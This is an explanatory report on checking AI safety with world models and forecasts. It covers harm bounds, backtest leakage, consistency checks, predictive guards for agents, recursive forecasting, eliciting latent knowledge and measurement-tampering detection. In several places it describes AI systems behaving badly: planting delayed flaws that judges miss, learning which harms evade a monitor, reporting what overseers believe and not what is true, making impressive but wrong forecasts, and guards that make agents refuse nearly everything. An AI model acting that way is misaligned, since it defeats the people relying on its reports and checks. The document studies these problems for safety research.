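where P(τ*) is the plausibility that the true theory, τ*, had before any data. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. If the true theory started as one of a million equally plausible ones, α must be below one in 20 million. The labeler then has to keep theories that the data have made extremely implausible, and one of them will probably predict disaster.

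Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small simulated game. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, seeking high rewards, but any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent began with 1,024 equally plausible theories of how the options' features determined the rewards. Over 10,000 games, a very small α prevented most explosions by rejecting nearly every action, while a large α allowed frequent explosions. Intermediate values did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging over the theories.

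So in this test, the proven limit kept the agent safe mainly when it made the agent almost useless. The paper lists this overcaution first among its open problems. One possible remedy is a mentor who shows the agent actions known to be harmless.

The game also shows how repeated risks add up. One guard used the true theory and rejected only actions with more than a 10 percent chance of harm, yet the agent still died often. An agent that took a 10 percent risk on each of 25 turns would have a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

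The limit has three further requirements that are hard to meet outside a game. The true theory must be among those the labeler considers, somebody must define harm and provide data about it, and a computer must calculate how plausible each theory is. An exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so the researchers hope to train neural networks to approximate it, but they warn that an agent might learn to exploit the approximation's mistakes.

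### Whether a model of the open world can be complete enough

Both programs depend on the world model including whatever leads to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover all the potential future effects that matter to the specification. If Carpenter and colleagues are right that people can't imagine all the relevant events, nobody can check whether a model meets that requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

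They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If its probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. The errors compound as they do in an event tree. With ε at one in a thousand, that minimum is 99 percent over ten steps but only 37 percent over a thousand. To keep the risk below one in a million over a thousand steps, ε would have to be about one in a billion, and testing can't establish an error rate that low.

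They also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is a good argument about deliberate takeover, but it does not apply to accidents, since an agent can delete a backup without understanding cyberattacks. Even a dangerous system has less to predict than a verifier does, because the verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose, not just the one it has chosen.

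Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and regulators or outside experts could challenge a written assumption much more easily than a language model's unexplained score. But the developer may still not know whether the assumption is true.

Dalrymple and colleagues add two safeguards. A monitor could watch for signs that the world model is wrong and hand control to a simpler fallback system. A developer could also verify the AI system for a limited time and then check it again, so that each forecast covers only a short period. Both work best when harm appears quickly. If the agent deleted the hospitals' backups during the first period, stopping it in the second would not bring them back. The specification for each period therefore has to cover the state of the world at the end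 of that period, including whether the hospitals can still restore their records.

Bengio and colleagues suggest not requiring a complete theory. People deciding whether to do something risky often tell themselves cautious stories about what could go wrong, without a theory of everything else. The researchers hope to derive similar limits from partial explanations, but list this as an open problem too. A partial explanation may be enough to reject an output if it includes one plausible story of disaster. Approving one is harder, because the labeler also needs some reason to think no important story is missing.

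That reason can exist for narrow questions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can describe most of what matters in those cases. The answer about drying powders is at the other extreme, because a world model that allowed for every combination of facts the user might already know would lead the verifier to reject nearly any answer, even the result of a coin flip.

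## Testing predictions before their outcomes are known

Suppose a world model predicts that deleting the hospitals' backups carries a 2 percent risk of losing records within a year. Nobody can check that forecast for a year, and even then a single outcome would reveal little about whether 2 percent was right. With a catastrophe, the developer hopes never to see the outcome. The developer therefore has to test the model on past events and on events that resolve soon, check whether its forecasts agree with one another, and measure how quickly its accuracy falls for events further in the future. Failing any of these tests is a good reason to distrust the model, but passing them all would not show that it is right about rare catastrophes.

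### Calibration on questions that resolve soon

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, about 20 of every 100 events it rates at 20 percent should occur. A developer could ask a world model thousands of questions whose answers will be known within a week, such as whether a software update will break something, and compare the forecasts with the results.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 5 percent of updates break something, a model that forecasts 5 percent for every update is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate dangerous updates from harmless ones. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average of (p − Y)², where p is the forecast and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. In this example, a constant forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0475. A model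 that assigned 50 percent to the riskiest tenth of updates and zero to the rest would also be calibrated if half of that tenth broke something and none of the others did, and it would score 0.025.

Good scores on such questions show that the model can predict that kind of event over a week, but not that it will do its best on distant ones. *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, imagines a model called Requiem. Its forecasts are excellent at one and two weeks and good at a month, but its three-month forecast of an election is polished and wrong. In training, Requiem was scored against the truth only on questions that resolved within about a month. On longer ones, it was rewarded based on another model's immediate impression of the answer, so it learned to make distant forecasts impressive instead of accurate. Requiem is fictional, but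 the shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings learned to behave in much the same way.

### Backtests and leaked answers

In a backtest, a developer asks a model about past events as if they hadn't happened yet. The developer gets the results at once, even for forecasts years ahead. It is difficult to make sure that the model has had no access to the answers.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that answers can leak in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be "no". At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and 10 percent in another, had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away.

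Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are restricted by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A model's stated cutoff, the date its training data ends, is also unreliable. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though it might have predicted the date from earlier reports.

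Questions drawn from news reports have a further bias, because journalists write about things that happened. They would report on a hospital group that deleted old backups and then lost its records, but not on the many that deleted old backups and had no trouble. A backtest built from such reports would contain far too many disasters, so a model that always predicted disaster would do well on it.

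The usual check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier questions, it may have memorized the answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared five leading models' scores on older and newer questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores forecasts of real events. All the questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized an answer, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. Models legitimately know more about the period around their cutoff, and this produces the same pattern in their scores as a leak.

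Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone cannot separate forecasting skill from the effect of leaks. If a model's average Brier score on the earlier questions is 0.15, leaks could have improved it by anything from 0 to 0.85, and more questions of the same kind would not narrow the range.

They also worked out which questions benefit most from a leak. Suppose that leaked information moves the model's honest forecast a fraction w of the way toward the true outcome. If the honest forecast would have scored b, the leak improves the score by

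b × w × (2 − w).

If an event happened, a 20 percent forecast made without leaked information would have a squared error of 0.64. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60 percent, cuts the error to 0.16, which is three-quarters of the reduction a complete leak would give. Leaks reduce the error most when an outcome surprised people and many texts in the training data discuss it. Famous disasters meet both conditions better than almost any other events, so they are among the worst cases for backtesting a model that predicts catastrophes.

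A developer can detect leaks better with information from outside the backtest. If the model's cutoff is known, the developer can look for a sudden jump in errors just after it. Such a jump indicates a leak, because accuracy without leaks should change gradually around the cutoff. This method measures only leaks close to the cutoff. A second method compares the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers, and treats any extra decline in the first model's accuracy as the effect of leaks. It works only if the two models' accuracy would change in the same way over time without leaks. Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found one sign of a leak at a cutoff. They found no significant leak at the cutoffs they tested in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

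A clean backtest is good evidence that a model could have predicted past outcomes, but conditions may change, as they did when a new AI model made attacks on known Firefox flaws far easier to build.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

Some errors can be found before anything happens. If a model gives a 5 percent chance that attackers will enter a hospital network, and a 40 percent chance that they will scramble the records once inside, those forecasts imply a 2 percent chance of both. If the model answers 4 percent when asked directly for the chance of both, at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

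*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing models that people can't grade directly by checking whether their answers are consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent, and rewording a question must not change the answer. The forecast total of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest can't fall from one year to the next.

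Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the size of a contradiction by how much money a clever bettor could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 percent chance, the bettor can sell it two bets for 60 cents each that pay a dollar if that candidate wins. At most one candidate can win, so the bettor keeps at least 20 cents. The researchers' version uses a market whose prices respond to trades. For a forecast p of some event and a forecast q of its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

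−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers counted as a failure. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent give a profit of about 0.057, although their sum is also ten points away from 100. The measure suits rare events because it gives heavy weight to the difference between a 1 percent and an 11 percent risk.

The models that contradicted themselves less tended to forecast better. For some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was above 0.9, while others were of little use. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, which anyone can use now. But they measured the correlation on events that resolved within months, and it may not hold for more distant ones.

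Removing contradictions doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks, the forecasts did no better on other checks or on real outcomes. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with a search tool, generated logically related questions, and trained a smaller model to revise each group of forecasts after reading the reasoning behind them. Contradictions fell by 82 to 90 percent, and the Brier score improved by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7 percent. A language model not trained for this task removed every measured contradiction when asked to reconcile the same forecasts, but it made the Brier score 4 percent worse.

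A model's predictions can be consistent with one another and still be wrong about the real world. If a developer runs a simulator a thousand times and counts how often each event occurs, the frequencies always obey the rules of probability, however unrealistic the simulator is. A simulator that contains no attackers would give a 0 percent chance of an attack and a 100 percent chance of no attack, and would pass every consistency check. These checks can therefore catch contradictions from a language model that answers each question separately, but they can't test a world model that counts simulated outcomes.

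### How accuracy falls with distance

A developer can measure a model's accuracy at a day, a week and a month, then extend the curve to longer periods. People who forecast well at short range also seem to forecast well at longer range. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters, the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days.

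Extending the curve assumes that nothing changes past the last measured point. Requiem's accuracy would decline smoothly for a month and then collapse, because its training changed at that point. The world can also change abruptly. For example, a model that predicts a security certificate will keep working is right every day until the certificate expires.

Short-term records may also not show which of two forecasters to believe about the long term. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and subject experts predict long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds them about equally accurate overall. That record gives no reason to prefer either group where they disagree about a distant risk.

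Zhao and colleagues measured the decline directly for AI agents in their November 2026 study of predictive guards. They gave seven language models the record of an agent's work so far and its next proposed action, and asked them whether a particular action, up to the sixth in digital tasks or the third in household tasks, would break a safety rule. The correct label for each action came from the recorded continuation of the agent's work.

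Several models' recall fell sharply after the first action, though their overall accuracy could still hold steady because most actions are safe. The decline was uneven, and some models' recall recovered at later steps in the household tasks. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' surroundings, kept fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly.

The researchers also had the models simulate the intermediate steps before judging, but this didn't reliably help. On digital tasks with the full safety rules, one model judged the sixth action more accurately when it simulated the steps than when it judged directly, but it caught fewer of the risky actions. Six actions may take an agent only a few minutes, so good recall at the first action is weak support for trusting a forecast about next year.

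### Three ways of using a prediction

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether predictions made agents behave more safely. They compared three arrangements:

- **No prediction.** The agent chooses its actions without outside help.
- **Optional prediction.** The agent can ask a world model what an action would lead to, and is free to ignore the answer.
- **Required prediction.** A guard checks each eligible action before the agent takes it. If the predicted risk is too high, the guard blocks the action and the agent has to propose another.

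The tests used two existing benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital tasks with limits on which tools, files and information an agent may use. IS-Bench consists of simulated household tasks, such as pouring water near a power strip. Four language models served as agents, and by default each also made its own predictions.

Each cell in the table gives the results without prediction, with optional prediction and with required prediction, in that order. The digital scores run from 0 to 100, and the household figures are percentages of runs. "Completed safely" counts only runs that the benchmark confirmed were both successful and safe.

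| Agent | Digital: safety | Digital: completion | Household: completed | Household: completed safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 77.6, 77.6, 77.6 | 23.0, 24.2, 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 96.2, 96.8, 92.6 | 20.4, 20.0, 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 98.7, 96.6, 94.2 | 28.3, 28.9, 21.2 |
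| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 97.5, 95.0, 94.0 | 27.5, 22.0, 26.0 |

Required prediction improved digital safety for all four agents by 3 to 10 points, though GLM and Terra completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks, it helped only Gemini, and the other three agents completed slightly or considerably fewer tasks safely. Optional prediction lowered digital safety for two of the four agents. When two other models made the predictions for Qwen, optional prediction again lowered its digital safety and required prediction again raised it.

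Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. In the household tasks, Terra never asked for an optional prediction, but its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower than without prediction. Either chance or the mere offer of the tool must have caused the drop, because Terra received no predictions.

Requiring prediction also increased the average number of tokens processed per digital task from 135,000 to about 850,000, counting both agents and predictors. That is 6.3 times as many. In the household tasks, requiring prediction increased token use to 3.2 times the level without it.

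### Safer behavior with worthless explanations

In the digital results, the agents behaved more safely when they had to use the predictions, but that alone does not show that the predictions were good. To test whether they were, Zhao and colleagues removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, damaged its key words, or reversed the whole prediction, so that "risky" became "safe" and vice versa.

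| Prediction given to Qwen3.5-27B on digital tasks | Safety | Completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Whole prediction reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result of trying the action on a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Qwen scored higher on safety with an irrelevant explanation than with a real one, and highest when every prediction was reversed. This is probably because a guard with reversed predictions blocks safe actions, which are most actions, so the agent does almost nothing and breaks few rules. With reversed predictions, Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety but only 4.7 on completion.

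Safer behavior is poor evidence of good forecasts, because a guard can make an agent safer by interrupting it, making it reconsider or stopping it from working, none of which requires knowing what will happen. A fair test would compare a guard that uses forecasts with one that blocks as many actions at random. The results for VANGUARD, the guard from *JANUS*, are harder to explain without good forecasts, because with forecasts it allowed less harm and let the agent complete more harmless tasks.

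The experiment is limited because every change except the reversal kept the original verdict of "risky" or "safe", so the guard could still block the right actions. For Qwen, the results show that the explanations added little to safety, but the verdicts may still have been useful. When the researchers removed, replaced or damaged the explanation, GLM's safety score rose, but Gemini's safety and completion scores both fell, so Gemini may have been using what the explanations said.

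Accurate predictions didn't guarantee safety either. In the last row of the table, the guard tried each action on a separate copy of the system and reported what happened, but Qwen's safety score was no better than with normal predictions. Knowing the result of one action doesn't stop an agent from making a bad decision later. In one household task, the guard blocked an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off. The strip had no working switch in the simulation, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor then rated the risk at 0.45, below the guard's limit of 0.7, so the guard let the agent pour.

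### How good AI forecasters were in 2026

The best AI systems have nearly caught up with the best people at forecasting ordinary questions about world events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments between AI systems and ten professional forecasters. In its head-to-head score, zero means equal skill and a negative score means the professionals did better. The team of the ten best AI systems scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives −1.25 for spring 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the summer, a difference far too small to be significant. The four best individual forecasters that season were still people, but in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, for the first time.

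The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports, in its July results, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving systems with an old human baseline. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this objection because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

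Part of the measured skill may also come from copying market prices. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters significantly beat that price on market questions after correcting for the number of comparisons, and 442 did worse. Forecasters assessing a new kind of AI output would have no market price to copy.

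These contests also cover short periods. The spring tournament's 297 scored questions resolved between January and May, and ForecastBench ranks a system 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The results are good evidence of forecasting skill over a few weeks or months, but almost no evidence of skill over a few years.

Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, while a risk label estimates how likely harm is if someone uses a particular output, which is harder to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

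Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a labeler. Hospital groups that let an agent delete old backups may also spend less on security, so attackers may succeed against them more often. The forecast probability of a successful attack would then be higher for groups that delete backups, even though deletion doesn't attract attackers. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, to study how well AI systems separate cause from coincidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. This matters for labels on code because the risk from a flaw depends on what attackers' tools will soon be able to do.

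### Thirty thousand uneventful cases

Skill at forecasting common events is poor evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones, because forecasting tests barely measure accuracy on rare risks. Suppose a harm has a true probability of one in a million, and one forecaster gives the correct figure while another gives one in a thousand. Over 30,000 such questions in which nothing happens, their total Brier scores would differ by about 0.03, while a single forecast of 50 percent adds 0.25. A forecaster could therefore overestimate every such risk a thousandfold and still lead a tournament.

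To support a claim that the rate of harm is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases in which no harm occurred. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no harm in that many cases would be

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 5 percent,

so a harmless record of that length allows the developer to reject that rate, or any higher one, with 95 percent confidence. In general, n harmless cases support a limit of about 3/n. If all 297 questions in the spring tournament had been about possible catastrophes and none had happened, they would have supported a limit of only about 1 percent.

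The cases also have to be independent and similar to the ones the developer cares about. If one agent deletes 30,000 old files at a single hospital group, and nobody attacks that group, the deletions count as one independent case. The developer has to follow each case for the full period the label covers, so a five-year label needs 30,000 cases that each remained harmless for five years. Simulated cases are quicker to collect, but they only measure how often harm happens in the simulator.

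### Forecasting the next forecast

Arun proposes a way to get honest long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about scoring well soon. The developer replaces one distant forecast with a chain of short ones. For an election on November 7, the chain would work like this:

1. On August 7, the model predicts the forecast it will give on September 7.
2. On September 7, it predicts the forecast it will give on October 7. The developer compares this answer with the August one and rewards the August forecast for being close.
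3. On October 7, the model predicts the election result, and the developer uses that answer to reward the September forecast.
4. On November 7, the result is known, and the developer uses it to reward the October forecast.

The October forecast is rewarded for matching the real result, the September forecast for matching October's, and the August forecast for matching September's, so the best strategy each time is to predict the real result. Each reward comes within a month of the forecast, and Requiem would have no reason to give an answer that merely sounds good.

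This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The method keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will eventually turn out from situation s. When the next situation, s′, arrives, it updates the estimate by the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where r is any reward received on the way, γ is how much later rewards count, and α is how far to move the estimate each time. In the election example, r is 0 before the final result and γ is 1. If the August forecast was 60 percent and the September one is 52 percent, the error is −8 points. With α at 0.5, the August estimate moves to 56 percent.

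In temporal-difference learning, these corrections gradually teach a system to predict. Arun mainly wants to draw out skill the model already has. The developer explains the scheme, and a model that seeks the reward should see that honest forecasts are its best strategy. The model therefore has to believe that the developer will carry out the scheme. It also has to care about reward, since a model that mainly tries to please its user could still say what that user wants to hear.

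Errors can build up along the chain. A model that can't predict elections makes that error once, in the last forecast. But if every forecast is too optimistic and also builds in the optimism of the next one, the biases add up. With 2 points of optimism per month, a forecast a year ahead would be 24 points too high. Arun notes that under some scoring rules the bias grows exponentially, but expects training to correct it quickly, because every biased forecast in the chain is penalized. How well this works depends on how strong the bias is at the start and how efficient the training is.

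The chain also needs a trustworthy result at its end. Without one, the forecasting model could predict anything as long as its later forecasts agreed. If asked whether AI systems will seize control, it might expect those systems to control the final reward, and so give the answer they would prefer. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover. Even if humans stay in control, the measurement may be faulty. For example, if developers judge an auditing method by whether it catches AI models they have deliberately made misaligned, the forecasting model is rewarded for recommending a method that catches those models, even if it misses real misalignment.

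Arun warns that recursive forecasts also become much less reliable when developers train another system to score well on them, because that system could learn to tamper with whatever measurement settles the question. This rules out their most obvious use in a catastrophe classifier, because ARC wants the classifier so that developers can train the judged model against it. Recursive forecasting is better suited to a separate check on ordinary harms that people can measure within months, such as how many hospitals lose records each year.

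### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a shared forecasting system whether their competitors will remain cautious over the next six months. It predicts that they won't. Each company decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and they all speed up. The forecast was accurate partly because it influenced their decisions. A system trained with rewards for accuracy could learn to make such forecasts more often, and they would pass every test based on outcomes.

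Possible remedies include asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, or building models that ignore how their own predictions affect people. Arun thinks both have problems. Limiting a system to forecasting would reduce its influence but make it much less useful.

Risk labels often prevent the harm they predict. If a labeler warns that an intruder could guess a water utility's reset codes, the utility will probably fix the login system, and no attack will follow. Anyone who later compared the warning with the outcome would count it as a false alarm. Blocking an output causes a similar problem, because nobody sees what it would have done. The developer observes outcomes only for the outputs that the classifier passed, and can't tell from those how many blocked outputs were dangerous.

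For small harms, a developer could check its labels by letting a random share of the flagged actions go ahead on a copy of the system, as the researchers did with Qwen. It would be easy to test an agent's deletion of spare files or a risky driver update this way. The developer can't check a suspected catastrophe by letting it go ahead in the real world, and a copy of the system doesn't include the attackers or the five months before they arrive.

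## Judging a system that knows more than its judge

A record of 30,000 harmless cases supports a low estimate of risk only if the next case resembles them. The next case may differ if an AI system chooses an output because its judge won't recognize the harm. Suppose the assistant writing the water utility's login system has read the utility's plans to connect the pumps to it in two years. The assistant could add a flaw that would do no damage until then. A judge who considers only the first year would correctly find no harm in that period and pass the code.

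A world model can cause a similar problem without choosing anything. Its calculations may include the harm while its answers to people leave it out.

### Selected errors

Suppose a judge catches 99 percent of the harmful outputs in a large test, and every one it misses is code whose flaw depends on the date or time. If a model writes flaws by accident, the judge will miss about 10 of every 1,000 harmful outputs. But a model that produces harmful outputs deliberately and has detected this pattern will write only flaws that depend on the date or time, and the judge will miss all 1,000.

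Let q_k be the share of harmful outputs that are of kind k, and r_k the judge's recall on that kind. A test measures the average,

q_1 r_1 + q_2 r_2 + …,

which here is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. Against a model that can recognize and produce every kind, the recall that matters is the smallest r_k, which is zero. A larger test would measure the 99 percent more precisely without bringing it any closer to zero. Developers should therefore report recall separately for each kind of harm and pay most attention to the lowest figure, though they can do this only for kinds they have thought of.

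Training can select for errors that the judge misses, even if the model has no intention of deceiving anyone. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, the judge can catch 99% of the harmful outputs, and the developer trains the model until the judge flags nothing. If training removes exactly the harmful outputs that the judge can catch, the rate of harm falls to one in 100,000. This is an improvement, but the judge catches none of the harmful outputs that remain.

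Searching for the best plan has a similar effect. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful but scores higher than any harmless plan, a plan picked at random has a 0.01 percent chance of being harmful. A developer who generates 10,000 plans and uses the highest-scoring one has about a 63 percent chance of using a harmful plan.

### The predictor and the reporter

A judge who knows less than an AI system could try asking it what it knows, but getting an honest answer is difficult. Christiano and colleagues call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Their main example is the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond.

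One part of that system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. Suppose a plan would let a robber take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. An accurate predictor will forecast footage of a diamond. To do this, it has to account for the picture, so its calculations must contain information about the tampering. Extra cameras might help, but a sophisticated enough plan could fool them all.

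The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, they let a weak AI system run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and know the right answers. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger system makes plans that people can't follow.

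Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A **direct translator** converts the predictor's information into an answer. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in the room, the translator looks through those points for the diamond.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted footage.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training because people judge every training case correctly. When tampering fools people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator would score better than the direct translator, because it would reproduce those mistakes.

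A world model for a hospital group could fail in the same way. It might calculate that the backup files are missing but give the answer administrators would reach from a screen that still lists them.

### A proof about training on answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument precise with causal influence diagrams. These are causal models in which some variables are decisions an agent makes and others are utilities it tries to maximize. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it.

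In one of their examples, an AI system has to say whether a piece of code is correct. Let Y be the truth, D the system's answer and E the evaluation by a human engineer, which determines the reward. Y is latent for the engineer if the engineer can't observe it directly. An answer D = y is truthful if Y really is y. It is honest if y is the value the system itself considers most likely, so that

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o)

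for every other value y′, where P_A is the probability in the system's own model of the world and o is what it observes. A football referee who trusts a good linesman and repeats his one wrong call is honest but not truthful.

The researchers prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable system with enough information. Rewarding true answers would then reward honesty, provided the evaluator always knew the truth. Two further results concern evaluators who don't:

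- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally will give the answers the evaluator believes. For example, if the engineer always approves reset codes based on the clock, an honest system would lose reward each time it objected.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, training may still produce a system that copies the evaluator. Both it and an honest system would earn full reward, so the reward can't separate them.

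Random mistakes do less damage, since a system that can't predict them may still do best by being honest.

The second result shows only that training may produce a dishonest system. It applies to methods that do not favor one system over another when both perform equally well, but real training may favor one, perhaps because it is simpler. The result also does not rule out methods that use a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it might be in reality.

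Their definition of honesty also covers only a system's best guess. If a system thinks that deleting the backups carries a 2 percent risk of losing the records, its honest answer by this definition is that the records will survive, but a risk label needs the 2 percent figure. Developers can encourage honest probabilities by rewarding good Brier scores, but only on questions whose outcomes they eventually learn.

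### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research (2023) turned the vault story into an experiment. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, they built four datasets of examples in which several measurements could all look good while the real outcome was bad.

In the simplest collection, short programs add and remove objects from a simulated vault. Three measurements check for a diamond's hardness, its shine and its name in the vault's printed description. In one case, some code adds an equally hard rock and makes the vault report the right shine and name, and other code then removes the diamond. All three measurements then wrongly indicate that the diamond is there.

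The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs in its internal calculations that the measurements were false. They had correct answers only for a "trusted" set of easy cases without tampering. One method also learned from harder cases in which the measurements disagreed. For example, if the hardness is right but the name is missing, somebody may have tried to fake the measurements and failed. A detector can learn the signs of such attempts, then look for them in cases where every measurement looks good.

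Several methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. Results were worst on a collection of ordinary programming problems, where no method beat the simple baselines. Some programs in this collection passed all their tests but were wrong, and it is the collection closest to the task of labeling code with subtle flaws.

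Only one collection concerned events that had yet to happen. GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that had to earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story described the system's plan but ended before the system carried it out. Some plans were to run a business, and others were to deceive an auditor with a fake bank website. GPT-4 then predicted what the auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and reading the list of transactions. The detector had to judge whether the money would really be there.

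The method that learned from disagreements did best on these stories but was still far from perfect. The answers treated as true were GPT-4's opinions about what would happen in a story, so the experiment could not test whether anyone had predicted real events correctly. Because the researchers used fixed collections of examples, no system was trying to evade the detectors, and the results don't show how well the detectors would handle errors selected to get past them.

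### Reading out what a model does not state

Later experiments have looked for knowledge inside language models that doesn't appear in their answers. Many use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether the conclusion followed from the premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. The conclusion followed in half of them, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained on problems with a different structure could still tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Given a random pair of one valid and one invalid conclusion, it scored the valid one higher 96 percent of the time.

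Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was visible in the scores the model uses to choose its answer. The model computes a score for "yes" and a score for "no", and gives the answer with the higher score. The gap between them, "yes" minus "no", was usually larger for valid conclusions, and it ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 89 percent of random pairs. But the "yes" score was too high throughout, so requiring a bigger gap before accepting a "yes" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, without any access to its activations. In a larger model of the same family, the probe ranked pairs less than one percentage point better than the gap did.

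The researchers also described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it had ended at a certain position. On long paths, the gap ranked 54 percent of pairs correctly and the probe 58 percent, barely better than chance. The model couldn't follow the path, so there was almost nothing to read out. Similarly, a probe can't find a forecast of harm in an agent that deletes the backups without working out that this endangers the records.

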